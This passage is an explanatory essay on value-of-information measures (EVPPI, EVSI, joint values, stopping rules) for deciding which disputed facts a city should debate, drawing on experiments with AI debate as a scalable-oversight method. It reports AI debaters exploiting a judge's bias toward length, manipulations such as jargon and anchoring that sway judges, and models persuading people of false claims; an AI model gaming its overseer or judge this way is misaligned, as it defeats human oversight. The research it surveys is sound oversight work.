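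In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) argued that the measures medical analysts were using measured only the likelihood of a different decision, not how much was at stake. Some of these measures were based on how close an estimate was to its switchover point, and others on the probability that the decision would change. Newer ones were based on entropy and scored how much a fact would reduce uncertainty.

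The following year, Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, tested the argument on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The original analysts had found that surgery followed by radiation was the best treatment, giving 108 additional quality-adjusted weeks of life. They varied their inputs in the usual way and judged the choice sensitive to five of them, above all to how much the combined treatment improved survival compared with a single treatment.

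Felli and Hazen gave each input a probability distribution and estimated the information values by simulation. Learning every input would gain a patient about 6 weeks on average. Learning any one of the five supposedly sensitive inputs would gain less than about nine days, or 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival with radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged. Felli and Hazen say this fits their general finding that the conventional methods usually overstate how sensitive a decision is.

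This is one re-examined study, and Felli and Hazen had to construct the probability distributions from the ranges and remarks in the original paper. Someone who read those remarks differently would get different values. Felli and Hazen also leave the decision-maker to decide how large a value must be to matter, and a patient might not agree that nine days is negligible. But their main point doesn't depend on the figures, because a measure that leaves out the size of the loss can't distinguish the running cost from lost trade.

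In Straub and colleagues' example of the three protection systems, two inputs have almost the same probability of changing the choice, 0.37 and 0.36, but knowing the first is worth €336,000 and knowing the second is worth €459,000. They consider the information value more relevant in theory, but have found the probability easier to explain to decision-makers, who are more willing to accept an uncertainty that is unlikely to change anything. A judge in a debate could reasonably ask for both measures.

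### The same facts under other weights

All of these values assume that an avoided admission is worth 0.1. The next table changes only the weight on an admission.

| Worth of one avoided admission | Net benefit of the zone | EVPPI of admissions | EVPPI of lost trade | EVPPI of running cost | EVPPI of visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.08 | −0.34 | 1.4 | 0.495 | 0.33 | 0.416 |
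| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.05, the weight of the resident from the earlier example, the best choice is no zone, so information has value only if it could make the zone worth building. Learning that visitors will come would raise the zone's score from −1.9 to 2.6. The probability of this is only 0.1, but finding out whether they will come still has the highest value of the four facts, 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26. Learning that the zone will avoid 100 admissions is four times as likely, but it would raise the score only to 0.5, which gives a value of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Nothing we could learn about trade or the running cost would raise the score above zero. The public meeting that spends its evening on visitors is therefore discussing the most useful question by the resident's weights, although it is wasting its time by the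 city's.

At a weight of 0.3 per admission, the zone is worth building whatever the answer to any one question. Even if it avoids only 20 admissions, it scores 1.5. A city with this weight can skip all four debates unless it can settle several facts at once, because a small health effect combined with lost trade could still make the zone a mistake.

The value of information about admissions is highest, at about 1.66, when an avoided admission is worth about 0.0865. At this weight, the switchover point, the city is indifferent between the two options, so almost any news would make one preferable.

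Straub and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied whether to build a basin to hold back flood water on the Danube in Bavaria. They varied one weight, the yearly discount rate on future flood damage. At 2%, the basin had an expected net benefit of about €6.8 million, and learning the size of the indirect damage from floods was worth €215,000. At 1%, the net benefit rose to €27.7 million, and the value of learning any input fell to practically zero. The value of learning an input was highest at a rate of about 2.5%, where building the basin and not building it were about equally good.

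They also calculated each input's share of the variance in net benefit, as in global sensitivity analysis. The shares were the same at every discount rate, with indirect damage at 34%. An analyst who used only that measure would have recommended more research on indirect damage even at a 1% discount rate, where it could no longer affect the decision.

Which facts are cruxes therefore depends on the weights a person uses, so two people can disagree about which facts to debate without either making a mistake. If the city and the resident wanted to hold one debate together, admissions would be the obvious subject, because the answer is worth something to both of them. Each of the other three facts matters to only one side.

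It seems better to make a separate list of facts to debate for each set of weights than to use a compromise weight of 0.075. At 0.075, all four facts have a positive value, and visitors come second at 0.39, ahead of lost trade at 0.3. The debaters would then argue about the running cost and lost trade for the resident and about visitors for the city, although each side has no use for the answers that matter to the other.

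The software package described in *vop_poc_nz* (2025) takes a similar approach to health decisions. When decision-makers do not agree on which costs and benefits to count, it reports the loss for every pair of perspectives instead of averaging them. For the zone, the city would lose 0.7 by its own weights if the resident's view prevailed, and the resident would lose 1.9 by the resident's weights if the city's view prevailed.

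### Calculating EVPPI in a large model

Calculating the zone exactly takes only 32 scores, because there are two options and four facts with two answers each. The work multiplies with every added fact, as Chávez and Henrion (1994) point out in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*. Twenty such facts would require about two million scores. Decisions made in several steps have a similar problem. The simplest algorithm in *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) checks every possible plan, and the number of plans is the product of the numbers of actions at each decision point.

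Real inputs also usually have a range of possible values rather than just two, so analysts use simulation. The computer draws a random value for every input, scores each option, and repeats this thousands of times. The EVPI then takes almost no extra work to calculate. The analyst averages the highest score from each draw and subtracts the average score of the option that does best overall.

EVPPI is harder to compute because the analyst needs an average over the other inputs for each possible value of the input being studied. The direct method is a nested simulation. An outer loop draws a value for the input, say the running cost. An inner loop holds that cost fixed, draws the other inputs many times, and averages each option's score. The analyst records the highest average and repeats the process for other running costs. EVPPI is the average of the recorded scores minus the best average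 score without information.

With 1,000 draws in each loop, this method takes a million runs of the model for one input. ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*, an explainer from a professional society for health economics, compares the method to repeating an ordinary simulation a few hundred or a thousand times. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) cites this computational burden as one of the main reasons analysts had made little use of EVPPI.

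Nested simulation also gives biased answers. If the inner loop is short, its averages are noisy, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. In the zone example, the true EVPPI of visitors is zero, because the zone scores 0.2 even without them. But an average of 100 draws will often fall below zero by chance, and the simulation will then count a gain from dropping the zone. On average, it will estimate the EVPPI at about 0.08 instead of zero. A longer inner loop reduces the bias but leaves fewer runs for the outer one. According to *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016), when the two loops are equally long, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs. Halving it takes sixteen times as many runs, compared with four times in an ordinary simulation.

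Newer methods avoid the inner loop by reusing the draws from one ordinary simulation. Suppose the city draws 10,000 scenarios. In about 4,000 of them the zone avoids 100 admissions. Its average score is close to 5.5 across these and close to −2.5 across the other 6,000. The inner loop would have produced the same averages, but the city gets them without running the model again. To find the value of learning about trade, the analyst groups the same 10,000 scenarios by trade.

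When an input can take any value in a range, hardly any two draws share a value, so the analyst has to group draws with similar values. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, describe a method that sorts the draws by the input and cuts the list into blocks. The difficulty is choosing the number of blocks. A single block mixes all the values and gives an EVPPI of zero. If every draw has its own block, the analyst is choosing the best option as though every fact were known, so the result is the EVPI.

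Regression replaces the blocks with a smooth curve. For each option, the analyst uses all the draws to fit a flexible curve that predicts net benefit from the input. The curve's height at a given value estimates the option's expected net benefit if the input had that value, because the effects of the other inputs average out. For each draw, the analyst records the height of the highest curve at that draw's input value. The average of these heights, minus the best option's overall average net benefit, estimates the value of knowing the input for certain. One set of draws is enough for every input, and the method works even when the inputs are linked.

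*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* illustrates the curve with a model of transport and health much like the city's. It plots the number of strokes that a change in transport would prevent against the share of fine-particle pollution that comes from traffic. The number rises with the share. The researchers in that example want an accurate estimate, so they look at how much knowing the share would narrow the uncertainty. A city choosing between options would instead look for the point where the curve crosses zero.

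Heath and colleagues compared the methods on two health models and concluded that regression was the best for accuracy, speed and ease of use. Regression becomes harder when the analyst wants the value of learning several facts together. The number of coefficients in one common type of curve grows exponentially with the number of facts, and the main alternative is slow when there are many draws. But for single facts, computation is no longer much of an obstacle, and in 2024 the Dutch National Health Care Institute made both EVPI and EVPPI mandatory in its guidelines for evaluating treatments. ISPOR's explainer describes the institute as the first agency of its kind to do this.

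Simpler approximations can mislead. Chávez and Henrion's method fits straight lines and assumes that the inputs follow bell curves, which makes it fast enough for very large models. For the zone, it puts the EVPPI of the running cost at 0.14, very close to the true 0.15. But it puts the EVPPI of visitors at 0.31, because a bell curve with the same average and spread allows for a small loss of visitors, which is impossible in the city's model. The debaters would then argue about visitors before the running cost, the same mistake they would make with a tornado diagram.

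## The value of a debate that may reach the wrong answer

A debate's judge sometimes reaches the wrong verdict, so a debate about hospital admissions is worth less to the city than the EVPPI of 1.5. The difference depends on the debate's accuracy, which is the probability that the verdict is correct. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from evidence that may mislead. The name comes from statistics, where the evidence is usually a sample, such as the patients in a trial.

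### Calculating EVSI

The formula is the one for EVPPI, with the uncertain evidence X in place of the fact itself:

EVSI = E[max E[NB(a) | X]] − max E[NB(a)]

Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, point out that evidence has value when it changes the choice, and that this value is at most the EVPPI of the facts the evidence bears on. The result isn't known in advance, so the formula for it averages over all possible results. A debate on one subclaim has only two, one for each verdict.

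Suppose the debate on admissions is 80% accurate, whichever answer is true, and the city starts with a probability of 0.4 for 100 admissions. The judge rules for 100 correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and mistakenly with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The total probability of a ruling for 100 is therefore 0.44, and the probability of a ruling for 20 is 0.56.

The city then updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. After a verdict for 100, the probability that the zone avoids 100 admissions is 0.32/0.44 = 0.727. After a verdict for 20, that probability is 0.08/0.56 = 0.143. Net benefit is still 8p − 2.5.

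| Verdict | Probability of this verdict | Probability of 100 admissions after it | Net benefit of the zone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 admissions | 0.44 | 0.727 | 3.32 | zone |
| 20 admissions | 0.56 | 0.143 | −1.36 | no zone |

The average score with the debate is 0.44 × 3.32 + 0.56 × 0 = 1.46. Without it, the city would build the zone and expect a score of 0.7. The EVSI is therefore 0.76, about half the value of certainty.

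A shorter calculation gives the same number. When the judge correctly rules for 20, the city avoids a loss of 2.5. This happens with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, for an average gain of 1.2. When the judge mistakenly rules for 20, the city gives up a zone worth 5.5. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, for an average loss of 0.44. The net gain is 0.76. With accuracy r, the EVSI is 1.5r − 2.2(1 − r), or 3.7r − 2.2.

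The calculation takes far more work for medical studies, because a trial can produce a huge number of datasets. The direct method is the same nested simulation as for EVPPI, except that the outer loop draws possible datasets. Heath and colleagues compared this method with four faster ones on three health models, one of which concerned a proposed chemotherapy trial with 150 patients in each arm. The direct method took weeks, while the other four took minutes or hours and gave similar answers.

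### Break-even accuracy

For this dispute, a debate that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.02. A verdict for 20 would lower the probability of 100 admissions from 0.4 to 0.308, barely below the switchover point of 0.3125. At 59% accuracy, the same verdict would lower it only to 0.317, and the city would build the zone whatever the judge said. The break-even accuracy is 2.2/3.7, or about 59.5%. A debate with accuracy between 50% and that level is worth nothing, even though health has the largest EVPPI of the four facts.

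For any fact with two possible answers, the break-even accuracy depends on the fact's EVPPI, V, and the currently best option's lead over the alternative, L, which is 0.7 for the zone. V is the average loss the city avoids by dropping the zone when it should, and V + L is the average gain it forfeits by dropping the zone when it shouldn't. The EVSI is therefore rV − (1 − r)(V + L), which is zero when the accuracy r is (V + L)/(2V + L).

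| Disputed fact | EVPPI | EVSI at 60% accuracy | at 70% | at 80% | at 90% | at 95% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 59.5% |
| Lost trade | 0.575 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 68.9% |
| Running cost | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 85% |
| Visitors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The accuracy a debate needs depends on the value weights, and people whose weights strongly favor one option are right to ignore a mediocre debate. A person who values an avoided admission at 0.0865 is indifferent between the two options, so L is zero and any debate on admissions that is more accurate than a coin toss has some value. For the resident who values an avoided admission at 0.05, no zone leads by 1.9, and a debate would need to be 91% accurate. At a weight of 0.2, the zone is far ahead and the required accuracy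 is 95%.

Like EVPPI, EVSI is never negative, provided the city knows how accurate the debate is. If the verdict is no more accurate than a coin toss but the city treats it as 80% accurate, the city will lose 0.35 a year on average.

### Paying for the debate

Suppose good sales records from similar cities would make a debate on lost trade 95% accurate, while the health studies conflict so badly that a debate on admissions would be 60% accurate. The trade debate is then worth 0.48 and the admissions debate 0.02, so the city should debate trade first, even though certainty about admissions is worth far more than certainty about lost trade. The admissions debate would be worth more than the trade debate only if its accuracy exceeded 72.5%. When two debates are equally accurate, the one about the fact with the larger EVPPI is always worth at least as much.

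Debates also take money and time. Heath and colleagues subtract the expected cost of a study from its EVSI and prioritize the study with the largest difference. For a debate, we can call this difference the net gain. The zone's scores are yearly, so the cost must be too. If a debate with expert witnesses costs $250,000 and the decision will stand for five years, the cost is $50,000 a year, or 0.05 in the units of the scores. The trade debate then has a net gain of 0.43, and the health debate −0.03.

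If the city could otherwise open the zone at once, three months of debating would lose a quarter of 0.7, which is another 0.035 a year when spread over five years.

The resulting rule is to debate the subclaim with the highest net gain and drop any whose net gain is negative. The city can also use this rule to decide how much to spend on improving a debate. Above the break-even point, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.037 in the debate on admissions but only 0.0185 in the debate on lost trade. If a second expert would raise accuracy from 80% to 85% at a cost of 0.1 a year, the city should pay for one in the admissions debate, where the improvement is worth 0.185, but not in the trade debate, where it is worth about 0.09.

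In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) penalized judges for prolonging a debate. Judges earned a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge at 80% on the right answer therefore had to reach about 83% to make up for continuing once. Judges still sometimes stopped too soon. In a third of their mistakes, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds.

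Extra rounds of debate are not always worthwhile, at least for AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model acted as judge. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. A single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

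### How accurately judges rule

The first encouraging results came from reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could see only in short quotations. The debaters were mostly students from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than the single adviser.

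Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with AI debaters and got better results. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% when they saw only the question to 88% with debate, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Selecting the most persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

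A debate on admissions with an accuracy of 84% to 88% would be worth 0.9 to 1.1 to the city. But the debaters in these experiments could quote a text that settled the question, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. A city arguing about a future zone has no text that settles the question.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate in a setting closer to a public controversy. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptics, judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Mainstream judges and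 skeptics gained about equally from debate.

For the city's debate on admissions, 70.1% accuracy would be worth 0.39. The judges' opinions before the debate, at 63.2% accuracy, would be worth 0.14, or about a third of that value. If the city's probability of 0.4 already reflects such opinions, counting them again as part of the verdict overstates the value of the debate.

The judges were also overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better) was 0.231 after debates. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The city should therefore rely on the judges' track record and treat their stated certainty with caution.

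In Carro and colleagues' experiment with 507 people, judges who ruled alone were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, which is below the break-even point for admissions. When small groups voted and the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, which would be worth 0.22. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not help.

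In this experiment, confident judgments were more often right. The researchers pooled the judges who ruled alone with those who also discussed the debate in groups. Of the pooled judgments, 61.3% were right, but among the 27.6% made with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right. A city that followed every verdict would gain 0.07. If it followed only the confident verdicts and otherwise kept its original plan, it would gain 0.16, provided that confident judges are equally accurate whichever answer is true.

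AI judges can be highly accurate after a debate mostly because of what they knew before it. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before the debates and 96.0% after them. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a particular belief about the topic. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the instructed belief was false, and raised it slightly when the belief was true.

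Accuracy was lower on questions chosen because capable models disagreed about them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers and one of them was right. Weaker AI judges that watched the two models debate were right 49.2% of the time on average, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. Their accuracy ranged from 32.6% to 69.2% depending on the models and the questions.

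Jiang and colleagues then changed the rules so that the models looked together for the crux of their disagreement and could change their answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1%. The judge contributed little, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. The method also assumes that both models are honest. Always choosing the answer of the better model in each pair would have given 64.6%, but the judge would have had to know which model was better. With stronger judges, ordinary debate was slightly more accurate than this method.

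### Errors that favor one side

The calculation so far assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Without that assumption, two debates with the same overall accuracy can have very different values. Suppose a judge always recognizes a small health effect but recognizes a large one only half the time. The overall accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the EVSI is 1.5 − 2.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. A judge who always recognizes a large effect, and a small one two times in three, is also right 80% of the time, but that debate is worth 1.0 because the judge never leads the city to reject a good zone, which is the more expensive mistake.

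A judge who ignores the debate and always rules for 20 admissions is right 60% of the time, but the ruling has no value to the city. The city therefore needs two accuracy figures for each subclaim, one for each possible answer.

Experiments have found several one-sided errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges who heard only from the model defending its own answer approved too many wrong answers. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models, where adding a critic cut wrong approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often judges rejected right answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

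Presentation also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, padding, a fallacy or an early anchor, which moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debaters may have less effect. Speaking order had a larger effect, with people right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

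*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment by the group that ran the 507-person study, in which an AI judge showed the opposite tendency and favored whoever spoke second.

A known bias does limited damage to a debate's value. If style shifted an 80% accurate debate on admissions by 8.6 points toward the large effect, the debate's value would rise from 0.76 to 0.82, because the judge would wrongly reject a good zone less often. The same shift toward the small effect would lower it to 0.70. The city has to know which way the judge leans to use these figures, and it can learn more about the effect of speaking order by running the same debate in both orders.

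### Errors that repeat

Taking the majority vote of several judges can improve a verdict. If three judges are each 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the debate on admissions is worth 1.12 instead of 0.76. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the city has paid for two extra verdicts that add nothing.

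Copies of one AI model are close to the second case. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they enlarged panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three judges to seven. When the judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority gave up correct answers. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that used different models and personas. A city using AI judges should probably vary the models and personas on a panel before adding more judges. That variety won't help if an argument is built so that nobody can find its flaw.

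Training debaters to win a judge's approval can make the judge less accurate if one debater learns to exploit the judge's biases. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward length. A word limit restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain. If the judge's accuracy was measured before such training, it may have changed by the end.

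### Contested policy facts

All of these accuracy figures require an answer key. Rahman and colleagues used claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, and they left out claims whose truth was likely to change. The number of admissions a zone will avoid can't be checked until the zone exists, and even then somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it. The 2025 experiment by Carro's group used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so the researchers could measure who won but not whether the judge was right.

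We therefore don't know how accurate debates on disputed policy facts are, or whether their accuracy is higher or lower than the published figures. It may be lower, because disputes often stay open when the evidence is mixed, and the low scores in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues are consistent with that. It may be higher with today's models, which can find and check more evidence than GPT-4o could, although they are also better at persuading people of false claims.

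The city may not need an exact figure for a debate's accuracy, because it can compare the plausible range with the accuracy each debate needs to cover its cost. If a debate costs 0.05 a year, it needs an accuracy of 60.8% for admissions, 71.6% for lost trade and 90% for the running cost. In the experiments from 2025 and 2026, only AI judges reached 90%, on questions they could mostly answer already, so the city can drop the debate on running costs. The debate on admissions would pay for itself at the accuracy Rahman and colleagues measured, but not at the 57.6% reached by the judges who ruled alone in the experiment with 507 people.

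## Several disputes: combinations, order and when to stop

Debates on admissions and on lost trade could each be worth the cost, but a city that holds both doesn't gain the sum of their values. Suppose every debate reaches the right verdict, so that each is worth the EVPPI of its subject. The four values then add up to 1.5 + 0.575 + 0.15 + 0 = 2.225, but the EVPI, the value of learning all four facts, is only 1.635.

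### The value of a set of facts

The joint EVPPI of a set of facts is the expected gain from learning all of them before choosing. The formula is the one for a single fact, with the set S in place of x:

EVPPI(S) = E[max E[NB(a) | S]] − max E[NB(a)]

*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for facts that are independent of the ones left out, as the zone's are. Analysts can calculate values for single inputs and for groups without programming by using *SAVI*, the University of Sheffield's online calculator for health models. According to its documentation, the group values are often more informative.

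| Facts the city learns | Sum of separate values | Joint EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions and lost trade | 2.075 | 1.5 |
| Admissions and running cost | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| Admissions and visitors | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| Lost trade and running cost | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| Lost trade and visitors | 0.575 | 0.63 |
| Running cost and visitors | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Admissions, visitors and lost trade | 2.075 | 1.635 |
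| All four | 2.225 | 1.635 |

Resolving the dispute over lost trade is worth 0.575 on its own, but nothing once the city knows how many admissions the zone would avoid. A zone that avoids 100 admissions scores 2.5 even if shops lose trade, and one that avoids 20 scores −1.5 even if they don't, so learning about trade wouldn't change the city's choice in either case.

Settling the visitors dispute is worth nothing alone but adds 0.12 to the value of settling admissions. When the health effect is small, the city would normally drop the zone. That would be a mistake if visitors were coming, because the zone would then score 2. The probability that the health effect is small and visitors are coming is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the added value is 0.06 × 2 = 0.12. The best pair to debate is therefore admissions and visitors, although admissions and lost trade rank highest individually.

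Chávez and Henrion warned that this lack of additivity makes it hard to devise any procedure that values facts one at a time. A debate that pursues one subclaim after another values facts in this way.

### Substitutes and complements

Two facts are substitutes if learning one lowers the value of learning the other, and complements if learning one raises it. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines both terms relative to a decision problem, because the value of information depends on how someone can use it. The same two facts can therefore be substitutes for one decision and complements for another.

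Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *All Substitution Is Local* that if no answer from one source could change the choice by itself, consulting that source can never lower the value of another. This explains the pattern in the table. Visitors are such a source, and learning about them adds 0.12 to the value of learning about admissions, 0.055 for lost trade and 0.21 for the running cost. Substitution can occur only when an answer moves the decision-maker across a switchover point. Admissions, lost trade and the running cost all have such answers, and any two of them together are worth less than the sum of their separate values.

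Two sources that can each push a decision past a switchover point aren't necessarily substitutes. In an example by Shah and colleagues with three possible actions, one source could tip the choice from a safe action to a second action, and the other could tip it from the safe action to a third. Each was useful alone, and consulting the first more than doubled the value of the other, from 1/16 to 9/64. They suggest that sources tend to be substitutes when they bear on the same switchover, which is the only possibility when a city has just two options, and complements when they bear on different ones. They have not proved this as a general rule.

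Their result also depends on a fixed list of options. If the city could set the daily charge at any level, almost any new information would change the best charge slightly, so few facts would have a value of exactly zero.

Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating and Distributional Adaptation*, found large complements in a model of breast cancer treatment, loosely based on a real one. The model compared current practice with a more intensive treatment that also used a new technique. The new treatment had a 99.5% probability of being the better choice. Only two of the 21 uncertain inputs had any value alone. These were the effects of the higher intensity and of the new technique on the cancer's return. Across all British patients, learning the first was worth 0.36 years of full health annually, and learning the second was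 worth 0.19. Learning both was worth 2.41, more than four times the sum. Learning all 21 inputs (the EVPI) was worth 3.37, and a third input, worth nothing alone, accounted for almost all of the increase from 2.41.

The strong initial preference probably explains the pattern. When one option is far ahead, bad news about a single input seldom reverses the choice, but bad news about several inputs together can. Analysts who follow the usual advice to ignore every input with an EVPPI of zero would therefore go wrong in the cases where the choice looks most settled.

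Glynn and colleagues recommend ranking the input with the highest EVPPI first, then the one that adds most to it, then the one that adds most to those two, and stopping when no remaining input adds anything. For the zone, the order is admissions, visitors, then lost trade. The running cost is left out because it adds nothing.

### Letting each answer decide the next debate

A fixed list ignores what the city learns along the way. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, distinguish choosing a set of observations in advance from following a conditional plan, in which each answer determines the next observation. The best conditional plan for the zone is short:

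1. Debate admissions. If the answer is 100, build the zone and drop every other dispute, because the worst remaining case is 10 − 5 − 4 = +1.
2. If the answer is 20, the zone scores −2.5 and visitors become the only single crux, worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Debate them. If they aren't coming, drop the zone, because even a low running cost and no lost trade would leave it at −1.
3. If visitors are coming, the zone scores 2, and lost trade is now worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Debate it, and build the zone only if the shops will keep their trade.

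This plan achieves the full EVPI of 1.635 and never requires a debate on the running cost. The city always holds one debate, holds a second with probability 0.6 and a third with probability 0.06, for an average of 1.66 debates. At 0.05 per debate, the net gain is 1.552. Always debating all four facts would give a net gain of 1.435, and debating only admissions and visitors would give 1.52.

The advantage over the best fixed pair is only about 0.03 a year, so a city in a hurry might reasonably hold both debates at once. The order matters slightly more. If the city debated lost trade first, it would still need the debate on admissions whatever it learned, and often one on visitors too. It would hold 2.45 debates on average, and the net gain would fall to about 1.51. The answer about trade affects the final choice only when the health effect is small and visitors are coming, which has a probability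 of 0.06.

### Stopping too soon

Disputes can have value together even when none has any value alone, so it can be a mistake to stop debating when every remaining EVPPI is zero. Suppose a city values an avoided admission at 0.3. All four EVPPIs are then zero, and under this stopping rule the city would build the zone without any debate. But if the health effect is small, shops lose trade and no visitors come, the zone scores 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. This combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the EVPI is 0.135 × 2 = 0.27.

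The city can recover that value at low cost by debating lost trade first. Three times in four, the shops are safe and the city can build the zone at once, because even the worst remaining case is 6 − 5 = +1. If trade will be lost, the city next debates admissions, and then visitors if the health effect is small. This plan takes 1.4 debates on average and costs 0.07, for a net gain of 0.2, or $200,000 a year. Starting with admissions would also recover the 0.27, but the city would need a second debate more often, because a small health effect is more likely than lost trade.

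The step-by-step ranking that Glynn and colleagues recommend has the same weakness. When every input has zero value on its own, the ranking stops without selecting any. They also recommend reporting the joint EVPPI of the inputs examined so far as a share of the EVPI, which would expose the mistake. Here the share would be 0%, with 0.27 still to gain.

A safer rule compares the joint value of all the undebated disputes with the cost of debating them. At 0.05 per debate, the four debates cost 0.2, less than their joint value of 0.27, so the city should continue. If the joint value is less than the cost of the cheapest debate, the city can safely stop, because any plan for further debate would cost more than it could gain.

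Between these limits, the comparison doesn't settle the matter. If each debate costs 0.1, debating everything costs 0.4, which is more than 0.27, but the plan that starts with lost trade costs only 0.14 and is still worthwhile. The city then has to compare plans. This is easy with four facts, but with twenty there are more than a million possible sets. Krause and Guestrin proved that picking the best set of a given size is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP-complete ones, even when the links between the facts are fairly simple.

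Checking pairs as well as single facts is a practical compromise, since twenty facts make only 190 pairs. At a weight of 0.3, the pair of admissions and lost trade is worth 0.225, so the debate shouldn't end. This check would still miss cases where only three or more facts together could reverse the decision.

### The value of a computation

Programs that search for a good move in a game have a similar problem, because they can examine only some lines of play. In 1968 James Matheson applied Howard's information value theory to the choice of calculations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of rational metareasoning, meaning reasoning about which reasoning to do. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and then continuing in the best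 way, minus the value lost to the time and other resources that all the computing uses.

That definition is difficult to use because it requires knowing the best continuation, which is as hard to find as the best plan for the zone. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore valued each computation as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program still soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefit and cost to reasoning, gathering evidence and checking results in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces.

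Choosing the subclaim with the highest net gain, and stopping when none is positive, is this one-step rule applied to debates. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved several results about it that carry over to a city paying a fixed price per debate:

- If the one-step rule says to continue, the best plan also continues. The rule can stop too soon but never too late.
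- Stopping is right if the one-step rule would also stop after every possible run of further answers. This is true of the zone once the city learns that it avoids 100 admissions. At a weight of 0.3 it isn't true at the start, because lost trade would be worth 0.375 if the health effect proved small.
- Under the best plan, the expected number of computations is at most the EVPI divided by the cost of one. For the zone at the original weight, this gives 1.635/0.05, or about 33 debates. The limit is very loose, but it could stop an argument that has gone on absurdly long.

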